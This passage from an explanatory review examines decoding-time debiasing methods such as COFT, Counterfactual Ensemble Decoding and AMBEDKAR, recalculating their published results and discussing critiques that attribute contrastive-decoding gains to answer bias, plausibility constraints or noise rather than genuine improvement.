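A different masked distribution would shift both men's probabilities together without changing the factor of 1.9. If the model treats an unnamed candidate as white, which two of the models tested by Tonneau and colleagues did, COFT pulls the predictions for all candidates towards those for white candidates.

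At λ = 1 the gap disappears, and COFT is the same as deleting the name and running the model once. A smaller λ keeps part of the name's effect, including some of the bias a developer wants to remove. Fayyazi and colleagues report inconsistent values for the best λ. One table lists 0.6 for LLaMA-2-13B, while another gives an average of 0.41 across tasks for the same model and selection rule. At 0.41, the factor of 5 would shrink only to about 2.6.

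The derivation fails if the two masked prompts differ. COFT uses as many placeholders as the name has tokens, so if "Ahmed" takes two tokens and "John" one, their masked prompts have different lengths and may produce different predictions. Pronouns cause the same problem unless COFT masks them too. In such cases, λ times the gap between the masked prompts' predictions is added to the remaining gap between the original prompts' predictions.

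The model's own words can also restore the clue, because COFT appends each chosen token to both prompts and never masks the generated text. If the answer begins with "he", the masked prompt then contains "he" too, and the model's predictions from it may again depend on the person's sex.

#### The filter and what its guarantee covers

After blending, COFT discards every word whose probability is too low in either the blended or the masked distribution:

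$$\min\big(\hat{p}(w),\,m(w)\big) \ge \tau$$

It sets the threshold τ using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off from held-out examples. For each held-out text, the program records the smaller of the two probabilities for the true next word. It then sets τ so that about 90% of those words would pass. With 999 texts, for instance, τ is the hundredth-lowest of these probabilities. If future text resembles the held-out text, the true next word will pass the filter at least 90% of the time.

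Fayyazi and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of counterfactual stability, but it concerns only whether the true next word stays in the set of candidates and doesn't limit the difference between groups. A threshold of zero would satisfy the guarantee by keeping every word, with no effect on bias. The true next word in human writing may also be a stereotype, which the guarantee would then keep in the set.

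The guarantee is also an average over many contexts, so it may fail badly for some kinds of prompt. It applies to only one token at a time. If the risk for each token is capped at 10%, adding up the caps for a ten-token text gives 100%, which guarantees nothing. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest calibrating on whole texts when the guarantee needs to cover more than one token.

The filter can still change the output considerably. In the earlier example of the Latino driver with a broken taillight, the model must predict who probably received a ticket. "The Latino driver" has a probability of 0.38 after the original prompt but only 0.05 after the masked one. A threshold of 0.06 therefore excludes it, and with COFT the model answers "the driver" instead. Both answers refer to the same person, so this change is more the removal of a description than of a prejudice. The continuation is better evidence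 for the method, because the model explained the ticket by saying that the driver "looked suspicious" under ordinary decoding but cited the taillight under COFT.

In the interview example, a threshold of 0.06 would remove "accent" for both men even without a second prompt, because the word's original probability for Ahmed is only 0.05. Some of the filter's effect may therefore come from removing unlikely words, as ordinary truncation does.

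#### Recalculating the results

Fayyazi and colleagues tested six open models released in 2023 and 2024. They state that COFT reduces bias by 20% to 40% compared with the strongest competing method, a conformal filter that uses no second prompt. Their own scores imply smaller reductions:

| Test | LLaMA-2-13B, against ordinary decoding | LLaMA-2-13B, against the rival filter | Mistral-7B-Instruct, against ordinary decoding | Mistral-7B-Instruct, against the rival filter |
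|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 37% | 16% | 37% | 17% |
| BBQ (questions about people) | 48% | 26% | 50% | 29% |
| BOLD (toxic text) | 36% | 16% | 35% | 17% |
| Utrecht (hiring) | 36% | 16% | 35% | 18% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 26% | 13% | 26% | 12% |

The paper's text reports a 34% to 41% reduction on BBQ relative to the rival filter, but the reduction calculated from the scores is 26% to 29%. The improvement over ordinary decoding is still substantial. Self-Debias, another competing method, reduced LLaMA-2-13B's BBQ score by 19%.

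A sixth result, on CrowS-Pairs, suggests that COFT increased bias. Fayyazi and colleagues subtract the usual score from 100, call the result accuracy and treat higher values as better. COFT raises this accuracy from 58.7 to 63.5 on LLaMA-2-13B. But the ideal is 50 with or without the subtraction, so the model moved from 8.7 points away from the ideal to 13.5.

They also compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B in a task using short biographies, tuning each method to its best setting that didn't lose too much accuracy. The bias score was 0.42 with ordinary decoding, 0.28 when a language model rewrote the prompt neutrally, and 0.11 with COFT. COFT's accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary decoding. This is probably the best evidence for COFT, since some of the competing methods in the main tests ran at standard settings.

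To separate the two parts of COFT, Fayyazi and colleagues removed each in turn on LLaMA-2-13B:

| Version | Average bias (lower is better) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| blend and filter | 0.129 | 68.0% |
| blend only | 0.149 | 67.9% |
| filter only | 0.171 | 68.2% |

Adding the blend to the filter lowers bias by 0.042, and adding the filter to the blend lowers it by 0.020, so the blend seems to have about twice the effect. However, a second table in the paper lists a bias of 0.196 for what should be the same filter-only set-up on the same model. The two tables differ by 0.025, which is more than the filter's apparent contribution of 0.020.

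COFT has little effect on general ability, lowering accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and common sense by at most 0.4 points. It slowed generation on LLaMA-2-13B from 120 tokens per second to 108. Computation doubles, but the delay is much smaller because the hardware can process both prompts in one batch. In a test that combined sex and race, masking both at once caused a larger delay of 22%, but left less than half as much bias as masking one attribute at a time (a score of 0.11 compared with 0.24).

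### Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding: averaging over shifted images

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts a model's internal representation of a photograph. The researchers train simple classifiers on about 1,000 photographs per group to find the direction that separates one group from another, such as men from women. During generation, the method moves the photograph's representation away from the group the photograph appears to belong to. For race, which the study divides into four groups, the method makes three shifted versions.

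A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a program can convert the state of any late layer into a provisional next-token distribution. Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding then compares the predictions for the original and shifted pictures at seven of the later layers and selects the layer where they differ most. It blends the two sets of logits from that layer and skips the remaining layers for that token.

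The blend weights each word separately. If a word has probability $p$ with the original picture and $p'$ with the shifted one, the original logit gets the weight

$$a = \frac{e^{-\gamma u}}{e^{-\gamma u} + e^{-\gamma u'}}, \qquad u = -p\log p, \quad u' = -p'\log p'$$

and the shifted logit gets the rest. Xiao and colleagues intend this to favour the picture about which the model is more certain. With their setting of γ = 1, the weights always lie between 41% and 59%, because $-p\log p$ never exceeds 0.37. The result is close to a plain average of the logits. It also doesn't quite do what they intend. For probabilities below about 0.37, $-p\log p$ gets smaller as a word becomes less likely, so the rule slightly favours the picture for which the word is rarer. In practice this hardly matters. Changing γ from 0.25 to 4 moved the bias score only from 7.86 to 7.99.

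If the shift turned a picture of a man into an exact equivalent of a picture of a woman, and the reverse, both pictures would produce the same blend of predictions. The final results can still differ, because the program applies a plausibility constraint that excludes words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, and it checks this only for the original picture. In the interview example, the same rule would allow "accent" for Ahmed, where its probability of 0.05 is above his threshold of 0.04, but exclude it for John, where its probability of 0.01 is well below his. Its final probability would be about 0.03 for Ahmed and zero for John. Checking the constraint against the blended distribution instead would avoid this.

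#### Results for sex and race

GenderBias-VL shows a model pictures of people at work, asks it to choose between two occupations, and repeats the question with the person's sex changed. Unlike StereoSet, it measures how much the answers for the two sexes differ. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Self-Debias | Asking the model to explain possible bias first | Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding |
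|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.24 | 23.33 | 13.61 | 7.90 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.70 | 14.82 | 7.37 | 4.10 |
| InternVL2 | 16.21 | 13.57 | 14.20 | 9.12 |

Self-Debias has almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because the text prefix it uses to provoke bias brings out little of the bias that comes from a picture. Asking for an explanation works better on two of the models, but it lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 68.5% to 62.1%. With Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, the model's accuracy is 68.9%. Part of that method's lead may come from tuning, because Xiao and colleagues adjusted the strength of its shift for each model and benchmark on a tenth of the test data but ran the other methods with their original settings.

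Blending at the last layer alone achieves most of the reduction on LLaVA-1.5, bringing the score to 11.09, and the choice of layer accounts for the remaining 3.2 points. The strength of the shift matters about as much as the choice of layer. Bias fell by 2.63 as the strength increased from 1 to 3, then rose by 2.75 as it increased from 3 to 9. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a strong shift makes the answers lean towards the group it introduces.

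One of their examples suggests that this can happen at the chosen strength too. The model is given a picture of a legal secretary and has to choose between "legal secretary" and "lawyer". Before the correction, it gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for the original picture and 77% for the version with the other sex. Afterwards, the probabilities were 76% and 82%. Xiao and colleagues report that bias fell from 16.4 points to 6.6, which is correct as an absolute difference, but the gap also changed direction. Averages of absolute differences would not show how often this happens.

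The method roughly halved a racial bias score for most tasks. In one task, the models saw faces and had to say which belonged to a terrorist. LLaVA-1.5 picked Black faces 39% of the time and White faces 12% of the time. After the correction, the shares for the four racial groups ranged from 21% to 29%. The choices were much more even, but the model was still inferring from faces who was a terrorist. A better answer would be that nobody can identify a terrorist from a photograph.

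The method also improved open-ended descriptions, reducing the difference in stereotyped words between men and women by 38% on average across three models. But for a photograph of a female chief executive, the correction changed her clothes from a brown jacket and white shirt to a pink and white outfit, as well as changing "attractive" to "professional". At least one description of her clothes must be wrong. The correction may have affected the model's recognition of visual details as well as its evaluation of her.

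The models kept their general ability on most tests, though Qwen3-VL lost 2.3 points on one. The method increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write 128 tokens from 5.5 to 7.8 seconds, while Self-Debias took 12.1 seconds.

The method needs more access than the others because it alters the model's internal state. COFT and CAFIE need only the next-token predictions, but many commercial models don't provide even those. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) requires neither weights nor logits because a second model evaluates each proposed token.

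### AMBEDKAR: choosing the most stable word

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) addresses bias about religion and caste in India. A small model proposes several next words. A larger model, trained on questions about the equality articles of the Indian constitution, computes each word's probability after the prompt and after an altered version of it. The program picks the word whose probability changes least. If the two inputs were the Ahmed and John prompts, it would choose "late" over "nervous" and "accent".

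However, AMBEDKAR changes words in the context, such as "violent" to "peaceful", and leaves the name of the community masked instead of swapping one group for another. It therefore selects words whose probability changes little with the tone of a story, which is a different goal from treating two communities alike.

The test is also unusual because the model has to fill in community names removed from news passages, and every correct guess counts as bias. For the religion passages, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report an average fall of 26.41 percentage points when GPT-2 Large makes the proposals and a Llama model checks them, but the figures they print for the six religions average 24.3. In their ablation, the share of correct guesses was 0.24 with the altered prompts and 0.25 in a version without them that also used a slightly different measure of change. For caste, both versions scored 0.15,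 so the altered prompts seem to add very little in either case. The method is fast, adding about 6% to the time per token.

### When the group matters to the answer

All of these rules reduce differences between groups, whether or not the differences are justified. The listeria question shows why this is a problem. Suppose "miscarriage" has a probability of 0.20 as the next word in an answer about women, 0.002 in an answer about men, and 0.05 when the program has masked the sex. These numbers are invented, and the scores are those before rescaling.

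| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary decoding | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| plain average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAFIE, λ = 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| COFT's blend, λ = 0.6 | 0.087 | 0.014 |

Averaging the predictions makes a warning about miscarriage as likely for men as for women. CAFIE almost removes the warning for women and leaves it with a higher score for men. COFT's blend is milder, but with the threshold of 0.06 from the taillight example, its filter would remove the word "miscarriage" for everyone, because the word's probability after the masked prompt is only 0.05.

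CAFIE is especially prone to this problem because its lists include professions as well as sex, race and religion. A good continuation of "The surgeon reached for the" depends on the profession, so pulling the prediction towards the one for a plumber makes the text worse. This may be one reason CAFIE lowers language scores.

AMBEDKAR's test counts relevant knowledge as bias. In one example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against the withdrawal of job quotas, and the model correctly fills in "Dalit", the name for castes once treated as untouchable. This answer scores 100% for bias, while the wrong answer "Muslim" would have scored zero. A model could therefore improve its result by knowing less about Indian politics, or by attributing events to communities that had nothing to do with them. There are good reasons to stop a model from guessing the identity of people in the news, but how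 often it guesses correctly is a poor measure of its prejudice.

Fayyazi and colleagues' tests of general ability are unlikely to reveal such losses, because they measure accuracy on arithmetic, science and everyday reasoning, where a person's group rarely affects the answer. A better check would use pairs labelled by whether the demographic detail matters, like those of Demir and colleagues, and count how many necessary warnings the model still gives.

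Fayyazi and colleagues let users exempt words from masking, so a hospital could exempt "women" in questions about infections. But the word might then lead the model to assume that a woman's pain is less urgent, and COFT would no longer reduce that bias. COFT masks the prompt once, before the answer begins, but whether "women" is relevant can change from one sentence of the answer to the next.

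## Whether the contrast itself produces the gains

An equalising method usually changes several things at once. COFT, for example, compares two prompts and also bars unlikely words. If a bias score then improves, the cause could be either change or a general shift in how the model answers. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for visual contrastive decoding, which contrasts a clear image with a noisy one to stop models from describing objects that aren't there. Two studies conclude that something other than the contrast improves the scores.

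### A push towards "yes"

*MAD* (2026) sets out the usual theory that degrading the picture should make a word that depends on it much less likely, while a word the model guesses from habit should stay about as likely.

Much of the evidence for the method comes from POPE, whose questions ask whether an object is in a photograph. The right answer is "yes" half the time. Yin, Si and Wang, in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and counted its "yes" answers as well as its correct ones:

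| Photographs and objects | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| COCO, random objects | visual contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, deliberately misleading objects | greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, deliberately misleading objects | visual contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The contrast produced more "yes" answers on both sets. This helped on COCO, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on GQA, where it already answered "yes" too often. Given only the noisy COCO pictures, the model answered "yes" just 28.2% of the time, because it could no longer detect the objects. Subtracting predictions that lean towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes".

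The same study includes a picture of fruit in which the model wrongly counted four uncut pieces. As the noise increased, its count fell to three, two and zero. Because the noise hid fruit rather than making the model invent any, the contrast had no invented fruit to subtract, and the answer with the contrast applied was still four.

Yin and colleagues then tried two crude substitutes that use no second image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On random COCO objects, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 86.7% with greedy decoding, 89.2% with the contrast, 90.2% with the added sentence and 90.0% with the forced answer. A gain of this size therefore requires no new information about the picture. These results don't prove that the contrast works the same way, since different methods can reach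 the same score. But with greedy decoding, the contrast worsened results on all four other benchmarks in the study. On one of them, the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

Pushing a model towards "yes" helps on some datasets but not others. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) separately reports that models have a built-in bias in how often they answer "yes", particularly on unfamiliar datasets.

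### The plausibility constraint on its own

Visual contrastive decoding also applies the plausibility constraint, which bars words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. This has no effect on ordinary greedy decoding, because the top word always passes, but it can change the answer when the model samples. Asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce "yes", the wrong answer, about one time in eleven. The constraint sets the threshold at 9.12%, which excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no".

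To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues kept the constraint and removed the contrast. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's results for random objects in GQA photographs:

| Decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 83.8% |
| sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% |
| sampling with the constraint and the visual contrast | 86.6% |
| greedy | 89.4% |

The constraint alone provides more than half of the gain here, and nearly all of it on the two harder sets of GQA questions. The paper's claim that the constraint turns sampling into greedy search is too strong. With two possible answers, the constraint excludes the less likely one only if that answer's probability is below about 9%, and sampling with the constraint is still four points less accurate than greedy search. The greedy result still undermines the contrastive method more than the constraint-only result does, because switching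 off sampling would have given more accurate answers than the contrastive method.

### Testing whether the contrast can tell right from wrong

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the contrast shifted each answer in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. In the run used for visual contrastive decoding, the model answered "yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly 257 times. A method that reduces hallucination should shift the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones unchanged.

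The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct "yes". An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The pushes below are in log-odds, and positive numbers favour "yes".

| Second input | AUC | Average push on wrong "yes" | Average push on correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
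| only the least informative parts of the image | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The noisy image made 96.5% of the wrong answers more likely. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), in the last row, has the best AUC, but it also pushes wrong answers towards "yes" on average, though less strongly than correct ones. The misleading instruction pushes in the right direction but too weakly to matter, because the median "yes" would have to shift by 3.16 log-odds to become a "no".

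A result near chance could mean the test is insensitive. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push that depends on whether the object is probably present, which scored an AUC of about 0.89 on the test. They also mixed small amounts of selective push into each method's own push, and the test detected amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average push.

The model has the information it needs. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state as early as the eighth of 32 layers could detect whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. But the run on the second input contains much of the same information, so most of it cancels in the subtraction.

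Another control replaces the individual pushes with one constant, the same for every question. A constant contains no information about any picture.

| Decoding | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| greedy | 85.5% |
| visual contrastive | 85.0% |
| its average push, applied equally to every question | 86.5% |
| best single constant | 86.9% |

Replacing the pushes with their average improved the results for the noisy image and for SID, and lowered the result for the misleading instruction by only 0.1 points. Any useful information about a picture would have to be in how the pushes differ between questions, and removing those differences did almost no harm. The best constant has a small advantage that the average push lacks, because the researchers chose it on the same questions they used to score it.

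The counts also show why a constant works. Half of the 9,000 questions name an object that is present, so the model missed 1,047 objects and reported 257 that were absent. About four in five of its errors were wrong "no" answers, so more "yes" answers raise accuracy on this test even if the model reports more absent objects. This makes POPE accuracy a poor measure of hallucination.

### Captions and random noise

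The earlier study relied mainly on yes-or-no questions. Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| visual contrastive | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
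| constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Both contrastive methods include the constraint, so the fourth row shows the effect of removing the contrast. Removing it improved the captions on Qwen and InternVL. Greedy decoding gave the best result on every model.

Long captions generated with the constraint still differ from greedy ones. At its usual setting, the vocabulary overlap between LLaVA's constrained and greedy answers was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 without the constraint. The constraint may help mostly by removing improbable words, whether or not the rest of the text resembles the greedy version.

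In their final control, the researchers kept the constraint but replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The share of LLaVA captions with an invented object was 51.4% with noise in place of the visual contrast, against 57.2% with the real one. For SID, the shares were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the real adjustment, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points for a share measured on 500 captions. If the adjustment reduced hallucination because of which words it favoured, captions should have contained invented objects more often with noise.

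This control covers only LLaVA and two of the methods. The paper is also unclear on whether each candidate word received its own random number. If the same number was added to all the logits, the probabilities would not change, and the control would only repeat the test of the constraint alone.

SID may be a partial exception to the general conclusion. Bendre and colleagues examined the ten most likely words at each step and counted how often the adjustment was positive for real and for invented objects. A positive adjustment does not necessarily make a word more likely, because other words' logits may have risen more, but comparing the average adjustments avoids this problem. In all three models, SID raised the logits of real objects by 0.34 to 0.70 more than those of invented ones. For the other two methods, the difference never exceeded 0.08 in either direction. SID's adjustment therefore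 seems to carry some information about the picture, although greedy decoding still produced better captions.

### Repairs and replies

No direct rebuttal of either study seems to have appeared. Researchers who still use the contrast have mostly tried to improve it. *CRoPS* (2026) argues that one degraded input cannot represent every cause of hallucination, so it contrasts the original input with several degraded ones.

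Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, accept the criticism and extend it to questions that a model should decline to answer. Across nine models, visual contrastive decoding declined only 3 times in 21,816 responses. Telling the model to admit uncertainty does not solve this, because a model looking at a noisy picture follows the instruction even more readily, and the subtraction then removes its effect. They keep the instruction out of the contrast:

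$$s = g + \alpha\,(c - r)$$

Here $g$ is a word's log-probability with the clear image and the instruction, $c$ is its log-probability with the clear image but no instruction, and $r$ is its log-probability with the noisy image and no instruction. This method beat the best earlier one by an average of 7.4 points on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The score rewards correct answers and justified refusals.

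All of these runs used greedy decoding, so the gain cannot come from reduced randomness. It could still come largely from the instruction, which ordinary visual contrastive decoding lacks. Answering "unknown" more often is also a shift in one direction, though probably a useful one here.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* defends the contrast as a diagnostic tool. Its researchers used the difference between runs with and without the image to predict which object words in 50 captions were invented, and got an AUC of 0.588. The paper reports that the model's uncertainty did worse, at 0.380, but a predictor with an AUC below 0.5 works better when reversed. Treating low uncertainty as the sign of an invented word would give 0.620, which is better than the contrast.

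Their decoding method also shows the familiar pattern on POPE. It found 82.1% of the objects that were present, compared with 76.1% for beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and selects the most probable. But on the questions about misleading objects, the share of its "yes" answers that were right fell from 89.6% to 83.0%, and accuracy fell by a point. Their best evidence is a test of free-form answers, where the method scored 3.55 and the nearest competitor 1.69. The researchers themselves are cautious about this result because the test has only 96 questions and one language model as judge.

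### How far the criticism applies to bias

The argument for visual contrastive decoding depends on the assumption that a noisy image brings out the model's habitual errors, and this turned out to be largely wrong. CID does not need a comparable assumption, because an auditor who replaces "Ahmed" with "John" wants to know how the predictions differ, and the contrast is that difference. It can still mislead the auditor about the size of the difference, or about its cause if the names differ in something other than ethnicity.

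COFT's blend is also safer in this respect because, as long as both groups' masked prompts match, it shrinks the gap by a known fraction, whatever caused the gap.

Published claims about bias reduction mostly rest on benchmark scores, which can improve for reasons unrelated to bias. Suppose a model approves loans for 50% of one group and 40% of another, and its scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Adding the same amount to every applicant's score, enough to raise the first group's approval rate to 97.7%, raises the second group's to 96.0%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 2, which would look like a success in a paper that reported only the gap, but the model still scores the second group lower and now approves nearly everybody.

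Reducing randomness can have a similar effect. In the interview example, sampled answers mention an accent more often for Ahmed than for John, but greedy answers never do. A method tested against ordinary sampling could therefore get credit for removing a difference that turning off sampling would also remove.

### Which controls the bias papers include

The two most recent equalising methods include some of the necessary controls:

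| Control | COFT | Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| constraint or filter alone | reported | not reported |
| greedy baseline | missing, since all methods sampled | used for free text; other tests take the likeliest option |
| random change of equal size | missing from the ablations | missing from the ablations |
| same push for every input | missing from the ablations | missing from the ablations |

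Fayyazi and colleagues found that COFT's filter alone reduced bias less than the full method, which is evidence that the blend contributes. Another ablation, which replaces the filter with one that uses only the original prompt, had an average bias of 0.158, but it is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether it includes the blend. If it omits the blend, the replacement filter did better than COFT's filter (0.171), which also uses the masked prompt. If it includes the blend, adding the replacement filter increased bias from 0.149 to 0.158.

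They also state that COFT reduces bias more than masking alone on StereoSet and BBQ. This is surprising because masking alone removes the group word's entire direct effect, while COFT's blend at its usual strength keeps 40% of the gap in log-odds. The extra reduction must come from the filter, or from benchmarks that measure something other than the gap between groups. A greedy baseline and a filter matched for strictness would help distinguish between these explanations.

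The objection about sampling applies less to Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding. Xiao and colleagues take the most likely option in multiple-choice tests and use greedy decoding for descriptions, so neither the method nor its baseline involves chance. Accuracy also stayed about the same on LLaVA-1.5, which makes it less likely that the method simply pushes the model towards one answer. The tests lack a control that shifts the image representation by the same amount in a random direction. It is needed because any disturbance of the representation might weaken its information about the person, and so reduce stereotyping. A second useful control would use the earlier layer from which the method takes its predictions, without shifting the image.

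Banerjee and colleagues came closest to a random control for CAFIE when they replaced the matching religious word with an arbitrary religious word. CAFIE kept most of its benefit. The arbitrary word still changes the religion, so this experiment tests the choice of counterpart, not the contrast as a whole.

For CID, the nearest equivalent is the swap within a group, which Yona and colleagues did not report. A tester can also shuffle the differences among the words. In the interview example, the differences for "nervous", "late" and "accent" are −0.02, 0 and +0.04, which can be assigned to the words in six ways. At λ = 50, greedy CID picks "nervous" in three of these assignments, "late" in two and "accent" only in the original. With a full vocabulary and many prompts, the tester could compare how often CID produces offensive words with shuffled and unshuffled differences. For the first word,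 shuffling needs no further runs of the model.

### What stereotype scores measure

Better controls would not help if the benchmark is unsound. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other datasets and found that it is often unclear what they measure. Some sentence pairs differ in more than the intended detail, some are ungrammatical, and in others it is unclear which stereotype, if any, the sentence expresses. A model's preference between two such sentences is weak evidence of how it treats people. CrowS-Pairs now carries a notice from its creators, who accept the criticism and call the dataset a poor indicator of social bias in language models.

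A model that chooses at random gets the ideal stereotype score of 50% on both benchmarks, so anything that makes a model's preferences noisier will tend to improve its score. Noise also makes the model choose more meaningless answers, which StereoSet's language score measures, but that score detects only part of the effect.

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement random noise could produce. It assumes that the model's preferences follow a bell curve across the test items, with the same spread for stereotype and language items. GPT-2 Large starts with a stereotype score of 63.9 and a language score of 91.8. CAFIE lowered the stereotype score by 5.9 points and the language score by 4.5. Noise strong enough to cause the same language loss would lower the stereotype score by about 2.4 points, or 40% of CAFIE's improvement. In the less favourable retest by Liu and colleagues, noise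 would account for about 1.8 of the 2.9 points. Noise would also raise the combined ICAT score slightly, from 66.2 to about 67.2. An actual test with random perturbations could show a smaller effect, but a noise control matters more on these benchmarks than on most because noise alone can improve their scores.

### Bias that stays recoverable

A method can also remove only the bias that a test measures and leave the rest. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Earlier researchers had adjusted these numbers so that, for example, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". After the adjustment, words with similar stereotypes still had similar numbers. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. For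 one well-known debiasing method, the classifier correctly identified the original association of 88.9% of the remaining words, compared with 98.3% before the adjustment.

Equalising methods do not change the model's weights, so the original bias returns when a developer turns the method off. In practice, it matters more whether the generated text still reveals the group. A tester could check this by training a classifier to guess from the answers alone whether the prompt named Ahmed or John. If the classifier did better than chance on questions where the name should not matter, the answers would still differ by name, possibly in words that no stereotype list includes.

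Recoverable information is not always harmful. A medical model needs to represent a patient's sex to warn women about listeria in pregnancy. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which bias inside a model did not always match bias in its outputs. Testing a model's internal representations therefore cannot replace testing its behavior.

### From benchmarks to realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared short artificial tests of gender and occupation with longer tasks that people might request, such as bedtime stories and exercises for English learners. The model that was least biased on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. The study compares models, not debiasing methods, but a developer who tunes a method on short tests also assumes that the results carry over to realistic use.

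The bias papers provide some evidence on longer text. Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding reduced bias by an average of 61% when models chose between two occupations, but the gap in stereotyped words fell by only 38% when they described photographs. Most of the benefit carried over, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on summaries and long answers from LLaMA-2-13B:

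| Task | Toxic outputs, ordinary decoding | Toxic outputs, COFT |
|---|---|---|
| news summaries | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| summaries of government reports | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| long answers to questions | 6.0% | 2.5% |

The quality scores fell by only 0.6 points on each task. The reductions in toxicity are large and were measured in text of realistic length, but toxicity is not the same as unequal treatment. A filter that removes unlikely words could also produce much of this reduction without a second prompt, and the table has no results for the filter alone.

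The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks provides a more demanding test, because realistic company details produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates despite prompts against discrimination. Removing the directions associated with race and sex from the model's internal state worked better, leaving gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. There are no published results for COFT or Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding on prompts of this kind, where a correction has to keep working after the surrounding text changes.
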